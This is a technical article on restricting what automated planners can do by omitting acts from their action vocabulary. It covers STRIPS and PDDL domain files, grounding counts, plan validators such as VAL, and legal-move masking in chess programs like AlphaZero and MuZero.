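# Closed action vocabularies: keeping a planner from forbidden acts by giving it no way to represent them

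## Planning, action vocabularies and three ways to rule out an act

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing in advance which acts to take, and in what order, to bring about a desired result. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of acts leading from a starting state to a goal. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace the field to about 1966 and to the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Planning problems have since arisen in freight transport, a NASA deep-space mission, bridge and video games.

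Planners of this kind choose from a list of acts that someone wrote beforehand, with a description of what each act does. This list is the planner's action vocabulary. An act missing from the vocabulary cannot appear in any plan. This suggests an easy safety measure, which is to leave out any act that nobody should ever do.

### How a planner finds a plan

Aiello and Georgievski's running example is a person locked in at home without the keys. Three yes-or-no facts describe the situation: whether the person is inside, whether they have the keys, and whether the door is locked. A state gives a yes or no for each fact, so there are eight states. There are also eight acts (get or drop the keys, open or close the door, lock or unlock it, enter, leave). The goal is to be outside with the keys.

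Every act has a precondition, which must hold before anyone can take the act, and an effect, which is what the act changes in the model. Opening the locked door, for example, requires the keys. The planner collects the acts whose preconditions hold in the starting state, picks one, works out the resulting state, and repeats the process from there until it reaches the goal. At the start, only "get the keys" qualifies. After that, the person can open the door or drop the keys, and once the door is open, they can leave. The finished plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave. If the planner had picked badly, it would have gone back and tried another applicable act.

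In the usual notation a state $s$ is a set of facts, and an act $a$ has three lists of facts, $pre(a)$, $add(a)$ and $del(a)$. The act is applicable in $s$ if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and taking it gives the new state

$$s' = (s \cup add(a)) \setminus del(a).$$

The search starts with an empty plan and lengthens it only by appending applicable acts from the vocabulary $A$, so every plan it returns contains only members of $A$. This holds whatever the goal is and however the program chooses among the applicable acts. The same is true of planners that search backwards from the goal, since they also take their steps from $A$.

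A real person in the locked house might break a window, but no plan will include that, because the model has no facts about windows and no act that breaks one. If "get the keys" is also removed from the list, no act applies in the starting state, and the procedure returns failure on its first pass.

### From STRIPS to PDDL

The practice of listing acts with their preconditions and effects goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote at the Stanford Research Institute for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave each "operator" a precondition, an add list and a delete list. For instance, push(k, m, n) requires that the robot and object k both be at place m; it deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n. The letters are variables, so one template (an action schema) covers every object and every pair of places. Most planning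 research kept to this scheme for many years. In 1998 a committee led by Drew McDermott of Yale drew up a common notation in the same tradition, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), for a competition between planners. Five systems competed that June, and according to McDermott (2000), in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition*, all of them solved problems in the STRIPS framework with slight extensions. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the language's manual, meant the notation to express only the "physics" of a domain: what kinds of fact there are, what acts are possible and what those acts change. They deliberately left out advice to the planner about which acts to prefer.

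Such a file is a domain model. It describes the object types, facts and acts that a planner uses to represent the world. The person or program that writes it is the domain author.

In their 1971 paper, Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS seven operators for its test problems, including climbing on a box and turning on a light switch. To turn on the light, the program produced a six-step plan: go to a box, climb on it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb on it again, and turn on the light. (The first climb is useless, and they conceded that the solution was not optimal.) But the robot, Shakey, could neither climb boxes nor work switches. Since a vocabulary need not match a machine's abilities, it can also leave out acts that the hardware can perform, which is how a closed vocabulary works.

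### What makes a vocabulary closed

An action vocabulary is closed when its set of acts is fixed before planning starts and the planner cannot add to it.

A fixed vocabulary can still be large. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a single schema for loading containers onto trucks, which stands for 45 million particular acts when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. The set of acts is settled only once the objects are settled too, and Bacchus (2000), who defined the subset of PDDL for the next competition, required every problem to list all its objects explicitly. The file can also change. The 1998 language let an author attach further acts to an existing domain through "addenda". An addendum that the author writes before the search begins makes the vocabulary longer but leaves it closed.

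The ban on additions by the planner itself is easier to break than it looks. Already in 1971 Fikes and Nilsson wanted STRIPS to define new operators from its own solutions, so that its repertoire could "grow". A year later Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, described how. The system replaced the particular objects in a finished plan with blanks and stored the result as a "macro action", which could then serve as one step of a later plan. On paper that vocabulary is no longer closed. In substance little has changed, since each macro unfolds into acts from the original list and cannot bring about anything that those acts could not bring about already. (A filter that checks steps by name would have to look inside the macros, though.)

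Agents built on language models can break the condition that the list of acts stays fixed. The software around such an agent, its harness, offers tools to the model and runs the calls, and several harnesses can load new tools while the agent is working. Ji (2026), in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, treats loading and unloading as acts in their own right, so the list includes an act that can lengthen it. For example, an agent that has to compute 23 × 17 without a calculator loads a calculator module, which adds a multiplication act to the list.

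If the set of loadable modules is finite and fixed in advance, the vocabulary can still be treated as closed by counting every act in every module, loaded or not. Ji points out that a fixed description can encode availability with laws declared beforehand. Anyone checking such a system has to read the whole catalogue of modules, because the active tools can change during a run. If the agent can fetch modules that nobody has looked at, the vocabulary is open, because there is no complete catalogue to read.

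### No expression, a filter or a penalty

Omission is one way to rule out an act, and it is easily confused with two others. For example, the panel in an office building's lift has no button for the machine room on the roof, so no passenger can ask to go there. The ninth-floor button works only if the passenger holds up a staff card. The first-floor button works for everybody, but a notice beside it reads "Please take the stairs."

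Going to the machine room is an unrepresentable act because the vocabulary has no expression for it. Going to the ninth floor is a masked act for a passenger without a card. The vocabulary can express it, but a filter removes it in the present state. Going to the first floor is available, though a notice discourages it. If a coin slot replaced the notice, the act would be available but penalised, and anyone willing to pay could still go there.

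In planning languages, preconditions mask acts. In the locked house, "open the door" is in the vocabulary from the start but is unavailable while the keys are missing. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot faces a heavy ball that requires charge, and its only legal act in the initial state is to move. Ji's notation distinguishes masking from omission exactly. The rule "nonexecutable $a$ if $\varphi$" keeps $a$ in the set of acts but removes it from the enabled set in every state where $\varphi$ holds. Unloading a module removes its acts from the active description altogether.

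A domain author who wants some act never to appear in a plan can therefore omit it or give it a precondition that nothing satisfies, and the plans will be the same. But the masked act becomes available as soon as somebody adds the missing fact to the starting state, or adds another act whose effect makes that fact true, while the omitted act becomes available only if somebody writes it.

A penalty is weaker than either, because it leaves the act open and only adds to its cost. Suppose a planner minimises total cost and an unwanted shortcut carries a penalty of 100. The planner will still take the shortcut if every other route has a higher total cost or if there is no other route. Advice is weaker still. Ghallab and colleagues proposed a marker for attaching advice to any PDDL expression, and stipulated that the marker not change the expression's meaning as far as the physics of the domain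 are concerned. Planners could ignore the marker, so advice constrains only those whose builders chose to implement it, whereas an omission constrains every planner that works from the file.

Masks and penalties can be compared directly in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program gives each act in its vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A mask makes the scores of invalid acts so low before that conversion that the program practically never picks them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, treats illegal moves in a similar way. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares the two methods in a small strategy game. With the penalty, the program could attempt any invalid act, and the game reduced its reward each time. The mask covered only the choices of which unit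 to command and which unit to attack. Huang and Ontañón left the other parameters unmasked for simplicity, so the program could still pick some invalid acts.

Leaving invalid acts open during training also discourages valid ones. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), when a program is corrected for an invalid act in a state it visits, the correction spreads through the parts of its network that all states share. It then suppresses the same act in states the program has not visited yet, including those where the act is valid.

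### What counts as false and what stays the same

Two conventions let a domain author keep the file short, and both of them give meaning to what the author did not write.

The closed-world assumption treats whatever is not stated as false. PDDL applies it to the starting facts unless the domain declares otherwise. In the locked-house example, the person lacks the keys unless the starting facts state that the person has them. A closed vocabulary restricts acts rather than facts and is independent of this assumption, so a domain can suspend the assumption and still have a closed list of acts.

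The closed-world assumption matters most for masks that require a fact to be false. Ghallab and colleagues illustrate one of their constructions with a plan to clear an area of friendly forces and then shell it. The shelling has the precondition that no friendly unit is in the area. Under the closed-world assumption, a friendly unit that nobody recorded counts as absent, so the precondition holds and the mask allows shelling that it should block.

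The frame assumption is the convention that an act changes only what its effects mention. It answers the frame problem, the difficulty of spelling out in formal logic everything that an act leaves unchanged. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled seeing this difficulty in a colleague's planner, which drove them to an "ad hoc" remedy in which an operator changes only what its add and delete lists mention. They called this "STRIPS assumption" arguably their key technical contribution, but also vague and flawed. A satisfactory formal account took many years, but PDDL adopted the rule anyway. In the PDDL manual's opening example, moving a briefcase moves everything inside it because the domain author wrote a clause saying so. Without that clause, a paycheck in the briefcase would, in the model, stay at home when the briefcase went to the office.

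### Planner or author

When a domain model has no way to express a forbidden act, the domain author, not the planner, guarantees that the act never appears in a plan. A different planner given the same model still cannot include the act, however fast it is and even if its goal is harmful. But if the author adds one schema for the act, the original planner may make it the first step of its next plan.

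On this test, most of the credit goes to the author. The planner deserves some credit too, because the masks are useless unless it takes its steps only from the list and checks preconditions correctly. Credit is harder to divide when permitted acts add up to a forbidden result, or when an act has an effect that its effect list leaves out. It is hardest to divide when the planner is a language model with general knowledge and one of its listed acts is to send a message containing any text.

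## How a PDDL file fixes the acts a planner can propose

A planner that works from PDDL reads two text files. The domain file holds the object types, the kinds of fact and the action schemas. The problem file adds particular objects, the starting facts and the goal. *Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains* (Grundke, Röger and Helmert, 2024) formalizes this division. A PDDL domain has finite sets of predicates (the kinds of fact), constants (objects that exist in every problem), operators (the schemas) and axioms (rules for deriving further facts). A problem adds finitely many more constants, an initial state and a goal.

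### A robot, four boxes and a camera

Take a small storage building with three rooms (r1, r2, r3), four boxes (b1 to b4) and two electrical outlets (o1, o2). A robot carries boxes between rooms, one at a time, and can switch either outlet on or off by radio. Outlet o1 runs a large fan that blocks entry to r3 while it blows. A security camera hangs on the same outlet. The domain author never wants the robot to disable the camera, and so has written no schema for doing that. The domain file looks like this:

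```
(define (domain storage)
  (:requirements :typing :equality
                 :negative-preconditions :disjunctive-preconditions)
  (:types room box outlet)
  (:constants r3 - room  o1 - outlet)
  (:predicates (robot-in ?r - room)  (in ?b - box ?r - room)
               (holding ?b - box)  (hand-free)  (powered ?o - outlet))

  (:action move
    :parameters (?from - room ?to - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-in ?from) (not (= ?from ?to))
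                       (or (not (= ?to r3)) (not (powered o1))))
    :effect (and (robot-in ?to) (not (robot-in ?from))))

  (:action pick
    :parameters (?b - box ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-in ?r) (in ?b ?r) (hand-free))
    :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (in ?b ?r)) (not (hand-free))))

  (:action drop
    :parameters (?b - box ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-in ?r) (holding ?b))
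    :effect (and (in ?b ?r) (hand-free) (not (holding ?b))))

  (:action switch-off
    :parameters (?o - outlet)
    :precondition (powered ?o)
    :effect (not (powered ?o)))

  (:action switch-on
    :parameters (?o - outlet)
    :precondition (not (powered ?o))
    :effect (powered ?o)))
```

A name that starts with a question mark is a placeholder, and the word after the dash is the type of object that can fill it. The requirements line lists the language features the file uses, so a planner that lacks one can reject the file. The last clause of move's precondition holds if the destination is not r3 or if o1 is off, and the model represents the fan only through this clause. The model does not represent the camera, though anyone who knows the wiring can infer its state from whether o1 is powered.

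The problem file is shorter. It leaves out r3 and o1 from its objects because the domain file already declares them.

```
(define (problem deliver)
  (:domain storage)
  (:objects r1 r2 - room  b1 b2 b3 b4 - box  o2 - outlet)
  (:init (robot-in r1) (hand-free)
         (in b1 r1) (in b2 r1) (in b3 r2) (in b4 r3)
         (powered o1) (powered o2))
  (:goal (in b1 r3)))
```

### Filling the blanks

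The schemas are templates, but a plan needs particular acts, so the planner grounds each schema by filling its blanks with objects of the right types, in every possible combination. Each result is a ground action, such as pick(b1, r1). *Domain*, a page of an online PDDL guide by Green, Dolejsi and Magnaguagno, gives the example of a wall-building schema with one blank for a site and one for bricks. Three sites and two lots of bricks make six ground actions.

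The general count is a sum of products. If $\Sigma$ is the set of schemas, schema $\sigma$ has $k_\sigma$ blanks, and $T_{\sigma,i}$ is the set of objects that can fill blank $i$, then the number of ground actions is at most

$$|A| \le \sum_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \; \prod_{i=1}^{k_\sigma} |T_{\sigma,i}|.$$

For the robot it works out as follows.

| Schema | Types of the blanks | Product | Ground actions |
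|---|---|---|---|
| move | room, room | 3 × 3 = 9 | 6 |
| pick | box, room | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 |
| drop | box, room | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 |
| switch-off | outlet | 2 | 2 |
| switch-on | outlet | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 37 | 34 |

The formula gives 37 because it includes three moves from a room to itself. The precondition of move requires two different rooms, so those three can never apply and the planner can discard them before searching. Grounding also simplifies the fan clause. For move(r1, r2), the destination is not r3, so the clause is always true and can be dropped. For move(r1, r3) and move(r2, r3), it reduces to "o1 is off".

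A schema with $k$ blanks of the same type, and $n$ objects that can fill them, has up to $n^k$ ground actions. Similar products gave the 45 million container-loading acts in the previous section. Because the number can be this large, some planners fill blanks only as needed during the search. They choose from the same set of acts but never list it in full.

Half of the inputs to this formula come from the problem file. Adding a fifth box would bring the robot's vocabulary to 40 acts, and adding a fourth room instead would bring it to 48. If somebody lists a third outlet that feeds a freezer, the planner can propose switching off the freezer, even though nobody has written a new schema. All these new acts are still of the five kinds the domain author chose, with the effects the author gave them.

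### From the list to a plan

The planner then checks which of the 34 acts have preconditions that hold in the starting state and finds five. The table shows one successful line of search from that state to the goal of having b1 in r3.

| Step | Acts that apply | Act the planner takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | move(r1, r2), pick(b1, r1), pick(b2, r1), switch-off(o1), switch-off(o2) | pick(b1, r1) |
| 2 | move(r1, r2), drop(b1, r1), switch-off(o1), switch-off(o2) | switch-off(o1) |
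| 3 | move(r1, r2), move(r1, r3), drop(b1, r1), switch-on(o1), switch-off(o2) | move(r1, r3) |
| 4 | move(r3, r1), move(r3, r2), drop(b1, r3), switch-on(o1), switch-off(o2) | drop(b1, r3) |

There are 34⁴, or 1,336,336, sequences of four ground actions. Only two reach the goal, the one in the table and the same sequence with its first two steps swapped. Planners differ mainly in how they avoid checking the others.

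### Every plan stays inside the list

The closure property formalizes the claim that a planner cannot propose an unlisted act. Let $A$ be the set of ground actions that the domain and problem files together define. Every plan the planner returns is a finite sequence $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with each $a_i \in A$.

The previous section covered planners that lengthen a plan from one end. The general proof assumes only that the program starts from the empty plan and makes each new partial plan by inserting a member of $A$ somewhere in one it already has. The proof is by induction on the number of insertions. The empty plan contains nothing from outside $A$, and inserting a member of $A$ into a plan that contains only members of $A$ gives another such plan. So every partial plan, including the one the program returns, contains only members of $A$. The returned plan is finite because the program stops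 after finitely many insertions and each adds one act.

This argument covers planners that insert acts in the middle of a plan. Other planners turn planning into a logic problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each ground action at each time step, and a solver sets the variables. The plan is the list of acts whose variables are set to "yes". An act outside $A$ has no variable, so these planners cannot propose it either.

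The proof does not use preconditions. A planner that ignored every precondition because of a bug would return plans that fail, but they would still be sequences over $A$.

The closure property restricts which acts can appear in a plan, regardless of whether they are harmful. Its proof uses the members of $A$ only as labels, so it would still hold if the domain author added a schema for flooding the building. The property also doesn't protect the camera. Neither four-step plan contains an act called "disable the camera", as the property guarantees, but both contain switch-off(o1), which cuts power to the camera's outlet. Computing which states the available acts can lead to is a separate problem, and in general a much harder one.

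### Checking a plan without trusting the planner

The proof assumes that the planner builds its plans by inserting members of $A$. A bug in a real planner could break this assumption, and some other programs do not build plans this way. For example, a language model that writes a plan word by word can name an act that neither file defines.

A plan validator is a separate program that checks a finished plan against the domain model. It replays the plan from the starting state, tests each precondition, applies each effect, and checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. Since it does no searching, it can be much smaller than a planner. McDermott wrote a simple one for plans that are plain sequences of acts. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) developed the best-known validator, VAL, for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL can check a plan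 from any source. Howey and colleagues also used it in a space-operations project to check plans that people had helped draw up and to suggest repairs to the faulty ones.

They argue that VAL is useful even for planners with a proof of soundness, because such a proof depends on how its authors read the language. Readings can differ on small matters such as the order of adding and deleting facts. The formula for $s'$ in the previous section adds first, while the PDDL convention is to delete first. Suppose the domain author forgot the inequality in move, and the robot moves from r1 to r1. This act both adds and deletes the fact that the robot is in r1. The robot stays in r1 under the PDDL convention, but under the other formula it ends up in no room and can never move, pick or drop again.

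A validator can have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found several in VAL. When testing preconditions, VAL joined object names into a single string, so if an act required P to hold of "OA" and "OB", it would accept a state in which P held of "O" and "AOB". They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL approved. VAL also rejected some correct plans and crashed on 111 instances from past competitions. INVAL, a slower validator that Patrik Haslum wrote to stay close to the language's definition, ran forever on some files with circular types.

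Abdulaziz and Lammich proved a validator correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which people write definitions and proofs and a small kernel checks every inference. They defined what a valid plan is for a large part of PDDL. The core definition took 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL, though they call the comparison only indicative. They proved that their checker accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid. Isabelle generated the executable code from the verified algorithm, and it was about as fast as VAL on competition plans.

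This definition of "valid" includes the closure property. The Isabelle source that Abdulaziz and Lammich published in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages* defines a plan step as a name and a list of objects. A valid plan is one in which every name belongs to a schema that the domain declares, every object fits the type of its blank, every precondition holds in turn, and the last state satisfies the goal. By the correctness theorem, any plan that the checker accepts therefore stays inside the vocabulary, whoever or whatever wrote it. The robot's two files use only features that this checker covers, so we can easily work out how the checker would treat altered versions of the four-step plan.

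| Change to the robot's plan | Where the checker stops | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Replace switch-off(o1) with disable-camera(o1) | step 2 | No such action schema |
| Replace switch-off(o1) with switch-off(b1) | step 2 | Parameter mismatch |
| Leave out switch-off(o1) | step 2, now move(r1, r3) | Precondition not satisfied |
| Leave out drop(b1, r3) | end of plan | Postcondition does not hold |

The unaltered plan passes, and the camera goes off.

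Users of the checker must still trust the parser that reads the files and the command-line interface that prints the verdict, because Abdulaziz and Lammich did not verify either. Users must also believe that the definition of a valid plan captures the intended meaning of PDDL. Abdulaziz and Lammich tried to make this easier to believe by proving further theorems about the definition, for instance that carrying out a well-typed plan never produces a fact about undeclared objects.

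*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extends the method to plans whose acts take time and can overlap. Such plans need an extra rule against interference. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) gives the example of two robots that pick up the same block at the same moment and, without the rule, both end up holding it.

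A validator can't check a planner's report that no plan exists, because it has nothing to replay. Wang and Abdulaziz explain that a proof of such a report can be exponentially long in the size of the problem, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. For plans with durations, they translate the problem into a network of state machines with clocks, run an existing search tool on it, and confirm the result with a verified checker. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz tested a leading planner against a verified one and found that the leading planner sometimes falsely claimed that a problem had no solution of a given length. So if a planner fails to find a plan that turns the camera off, that doesn't prove that no such plan exists.

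### A domain file that takes its acts from the problem file

In the robot example, the domain author wrote all five kinds of act, and the problem file could only supply more objects for them. PDDL does not require this arrangement. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) presents a domain file with a single schema, apply(a), that can reproduce any planning problem once its blanks are filled.

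A PDDL domain file can represent acts as objects. The file has two types, action and proposition, where a proposition is a fact with no variables, such as "b1 is in r1". It has four predicates. Three of them, pre(a, p), add(a, p) and del(a, p), record that p is a precondition, an added fact or a deleted fact of a. The fourth, true(p), records that p currently holds. The schema apply(a) is applicable when every p with pre(a, p) is true. It makes every p with add(a, p) true, and every p with del(a, p) false unless a also adds it. All the information about what a does is therefore in the starting facts, which are part of the problem file.

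The robot's problem can be rewritten in this form. Preconditions here can only require that something is true, so "o1 is off" becomes a proposition of its own, and switching off o1 takes three lines:

```
(pre switch-off-o1 powered-o1)
(add switch-off-o1 unpowered-o1)
(del switch-off-o1 powered-o1)
```

The complete problem file declares 34 actions and 24 propositions as objects. It needs 164 facts to describe the actions and 8 to describe the starting state. The counting formula still works. The one schema has one blank that 34 objects can fill, so there are 34 ground actions. The plan becomes apply(pick-b1-r1), apply(switch-off-o1), apply(move-r1-r3), apply(drop-b1-r3).

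Suppose the author of the problem file declares one more action, disable-camera, and one more proposition, camera-off, and adds the fact (add disable-camera camera-off). There are now 35 ground actions. The new one has no preconditions, so it is applicable everywhere, and if the goal is camera-off, the planner returns a one-step plan. The domain file has not changed. The closure property still holds, because $A$ was always the set that both files define together, and a validator will approve the plan. So a fixed domain file does not by itself close the vocabulary, and whoever writes the problem file may be adding actions. In many settings that person is not the domain author, since the files are separate so that a domain can be written once and used with a new problem for every task.

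Acts written as data are also easy to get wrong. Haslum and Corrêa give an example in which a robot hand stacks three blocks. The file declares a proposition hand_empty, but the preconditions of the three pickup acts refer to "hand_emtpy". Because the schema tests only declared propositions, a planner that accepted the misspelt name would drop the condition without warning, and could plan to pick up a block when the hand is already full.

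A reviewer would probably notice a schema called "apply" and a type called "action", but other versions are less conspicuous. Haslum and Corrêa also give a family of domains without types, in which a single fact describes a whole act. Each domain fixes how many of the fact's arguments are for preconditions, additions and deletions. The robot's acts would fit the domain with three arguments for preconditions, two for additions and two for deletions. Even the domain with two, one and one is enough for the usual encoding of Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer) as planning problems.

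This construction requires every act to be ground before it can become an object, which can make the problem file exponentially larger than the original pair of files. Haslum and Corrêa argue that no universal domain in ordinary PDDL can avoid this. If a universal domain's predicates have at most $k$ blanks, a problem with $m$ objects has at most $m^k$ propositions and so at most $2^{m^k}$ states, and a shortest plan never needs to visit a state twice. But there are domain and problem files with a combined size of roughly $n \log n$ whose shortest plan has $2^{2^{n-1}}$ steps. To represent these, $m^k$ must be at least $2^{n-1}$, so $m$ must be at least $2^{(n-1)/k}$, which grows exponentially with $n$. This limit does little to prevent smuggled acts, since one extra act adds only a few lines.

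Some domains fall between the robot's domain and the universal one. The robot's domain file names r3 and o1 in the clause about the fan, so the problem author cannot change that clause. A more general domain file might instead declare a predicate blocks(o, r) and leave the problem file to state which outlets block which rooms. The problem author could then unblock r3 by leaving out one fact.

Grundke and colleagues observe that a PDDL domain admits problems that nobody intended, such as one in which block A rests on block B and B rests on A. The robot's domain has the same weakness. If a problem file starts the robot in r1 and r3 at once, the planner can take pick(b1, r1) and then drop(b1, r3), and the fan never matters. Grundke and colleagues propose that the domain author add axioms that derive a fact "legal" from the starting facts, and that only problems for which "legal" is true count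 as part of the domain. For a fixed domain, this test takes time polynomial in the size of the problem file. With the universal domain, such a rule could outlaw any act that adds camera-off, but it would identify the proposition by name, and a problem author could call it something else.

An act's name matters again when the robot carries it out. The step apply(disable-camera) affects a real camera only if the robot's software has a routine attached to that name. An operator can therefore freeze the vocabulary after grounding, by keeping the list of 34 ground actions with their preconditions and effects and refusing any pair of files that produces a different list. Someone still has to review the list before freezing it, which takes a few minutes for 34 entries but is impossible for 45 million. For a list that long, the reviewer has to go back to the schemas and check that none of them takes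 its effects from facts in the problem file. In the original version of PDDL, specified by Ghallab and colleagues, the reviewer also has to follow the "extends" line, through which a domain inherits acts from other domain files.

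## Move generators in games

A chess program is a planner with an opponent. It searches for moves that lead to a win, but it can only consider moves that its move generator lists. The move generator serves the same purpose as the precondition checks for the robot in the storage building, which could take 5 of its 34 ground actions at the start. A chess player has 20 legal moves to choose from at the start. Because the rules of chess are undisputed, it is easy to measure whether a program follows them, and researchers have done so for very different kinds of programs.

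### How a chess program lists legal moves

The usual procedure has two steps, which Acher and Jézéquel (2026) outline in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* The generator first lists every square that each piece of the side to move could reach by its own way of moving. A bishop, for instance, slides along each diagonal until it meets the edge of the board or another piece, which it can capture if it is an enemy. Castling, pawn promotion and en passant (a pawn's capture of an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it) need extra code.

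Programmers call the moves on this list pseudo-legal because some of them may leave the player's own king under attack, which the rules forbid. A legality filter then tries each move on the program's internal board and drops it if an enemy piece could capture the king in the resulting position. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a knight on e2, and Black has a rook on e8 with no other piece in the way. The knight has six pseudo-legal moves, and the filter removes all six because each would expose the king to the rook.

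The filter is a mask like the robot's preconditions, except that they tested the state before an act and it tests the state after.

### Testing the generator by counting

A small error in a move generator can go unnoticed for many games. To find such errors, programmers use a test known as perft (short for "performance test"). The program counts every sequence of legal moves of a given length from a fixed position, and the programmer compares the count with a published total. Length is measured in half-moves, or plies, where one half-move is a move by one player. If $L(s)$ is the generator's list for position $s$, and $s \cdot m$ is the position after move $m$, the count to depth $d$ is

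$$N(s,0) = 1, \qquad N(s,d) = \sum_{m \in L(s)} N(s \cdot m,\; d-1).$$

*Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply*, an entry in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the number of possible move sequences from the opening position for up to 15 half-moves. There are about 2 × 10²¹ sequences of 15 half-moves. The web page *Statistics on chess games* gives the same totals for fewer than 15 half-moves and counts checks and checkmates separately.

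| Half-moves | Sequences | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | pawn and knight moves |
| 2 | 400 | nothing new |
| 3 | 8,902 | captures; checks (12 sequences end in one) |
| 4 | 197,281 | checkmates (8 sequences end in one) |
| 5 | 4,865,609 | en passant by White |
| 6 | 119,060,324 | en passant by Black |
| 7 | 3,195,901,860 | castling by White |

The first two totals are easy to check by hand. White can move any of eight pawns by one or two squares, or either knight to one of two squares, which makes 20 moves. Black has 20 replies to each. The eight checkmates at depth four are all versions of fool's mate. White advances the f-pawn by one or two squares and the g-pawn by two, in either order, Black advances the e-pawn by one or two squares, and Black's queen gives mate on h4. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 sequences.

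Counting only to small depths catches few errors. A generator with no legality filter would get the first three totals right, because no pseudo-legal move in the first three half-moves can expose the mover's own king. It would fail at depth four, where it would include replies that ignore the 12 checks Black can face. Stopping at depth four also leaves en passant and castling untested. No pawn can promote before the ninth half-move, so programmers also run the count from other positions where the rarer moves occur sooner.

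Acher and Jézéquel call passing perft "strong evidence" that a generator is correct. It isn't proof, since an error that adds sequences could cancel one that removes them, though this is unlikely to happen at several depths at once. Few domain authors have a test this good, because there is no published count of the correct four-step plans for, say, a storage building.

### AlphaZero's slots and its mask

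AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no knowledge of the game beyond the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how AlphaZero's neural network represents a move. For every position, the network outputs a probability for each of 4,672 slots, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 kinds of move. The kinds are 56 queen moves (eight directions, one to seven squares), 8 knight jumps and 9 underpromotions, in which a pawn becomes a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen. A slot specifies the starting square and the kind of move but not the piece, so "from e2, two squares forward" is a pawn move if a pawn stands on e2 and a rook move if a rook stands there.

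AlphaZero cannot represent bribing its opponent because no slot in its move output stands for that act. Training cannot change this, since it adjusts the probabilities in the slots but does not add slots.

The slots include many illegal moves, so a mask forms a second layer. Silver and colleagues supplied the program with a simulator that implements the rules. In each position the simulator determines which moves are legal, and the program sets the probability of every other slot to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. If $p_a$ is the network's probability for slot $a$, and $m_a$ is 1 for a legal move and 0 for an illegal one, the probability after masking is

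$$p'_a = \frac{m_a\, p_a}{\sum_b m_b\, p_b}.$$

In the opening position, 20 slots are legal and the mask removes the other 4,652. If the network gave the 20 legal moves a total probability of 0.8, each move's probability would rise by a quarter.

Only 1,858 slots can ever hold a legal move: 1,456 queen moves and 336 knight moves, counted from all 64 starting squares on an empty board, and 66 underpromotions. The mask always removes the other 2,814, which lead off the board or promote a pawn that isn't on the seventh rank. Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of moves in place of the grid, and the final result was almost identical, though training was slightly slower.

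A bug in the simulator could let AlphaZero make an illegal move only if its fixed move vocabulary already included that move. If the bug allowed pawns to step sideways, AlphaZero could play "from e4, one square to the right" at once, but it still could not offer a bribe, because the vocabulary has no entry for one.

However, the slots do not cover everything the whole system could do. In its matches, AlphaZero could resign when its winning chances fell to 5 percent. No slot stands for resigning, so this act came from a rule outside the network. A full list of what a program can do must also include the acts that the surrounding software performs for it.

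### MuZero plans with moves that are not legal

AlphaZero masks out illegal moves throughout its search. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by simulating many lines of play (800 per move in training), favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has tried less often. A simulator of the game lists the legal moves at every point in the tree, computes the position after each move, and determines when the game is over.

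DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searches without the simulator. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, one of its networks turns the position into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and another predicts how a move changes that state. The hidden state need not correspond to a real board. MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root of the tree, which is the actual position in the game. Deeper in the tree, the search can try any move in the vocabulary, legal or not. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

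A program whose network rarely predicts illegal moves can still search some. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained their own MuZero models on five games, each with an additional network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board. They drew part of a search tree for Gomoku, a game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Five of the ten positions in the drawing were impossible. In one, the program had placed a stone on an occupied point, and in another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The pictures of these positions were blurry, which Guei and colleagues take as a sign that the model was unfamiliar with them.

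The drawing shows a single tree from a model far smaller than DeepMind's, so we can't tell from it how common such positions are in the original program. But Guei and colleagues also counted positions beyond the end of the game across many search trees. These positions made up a larger share as the game neared its end and as the search got larger, as expected, since fewer valid moves remain to explore.

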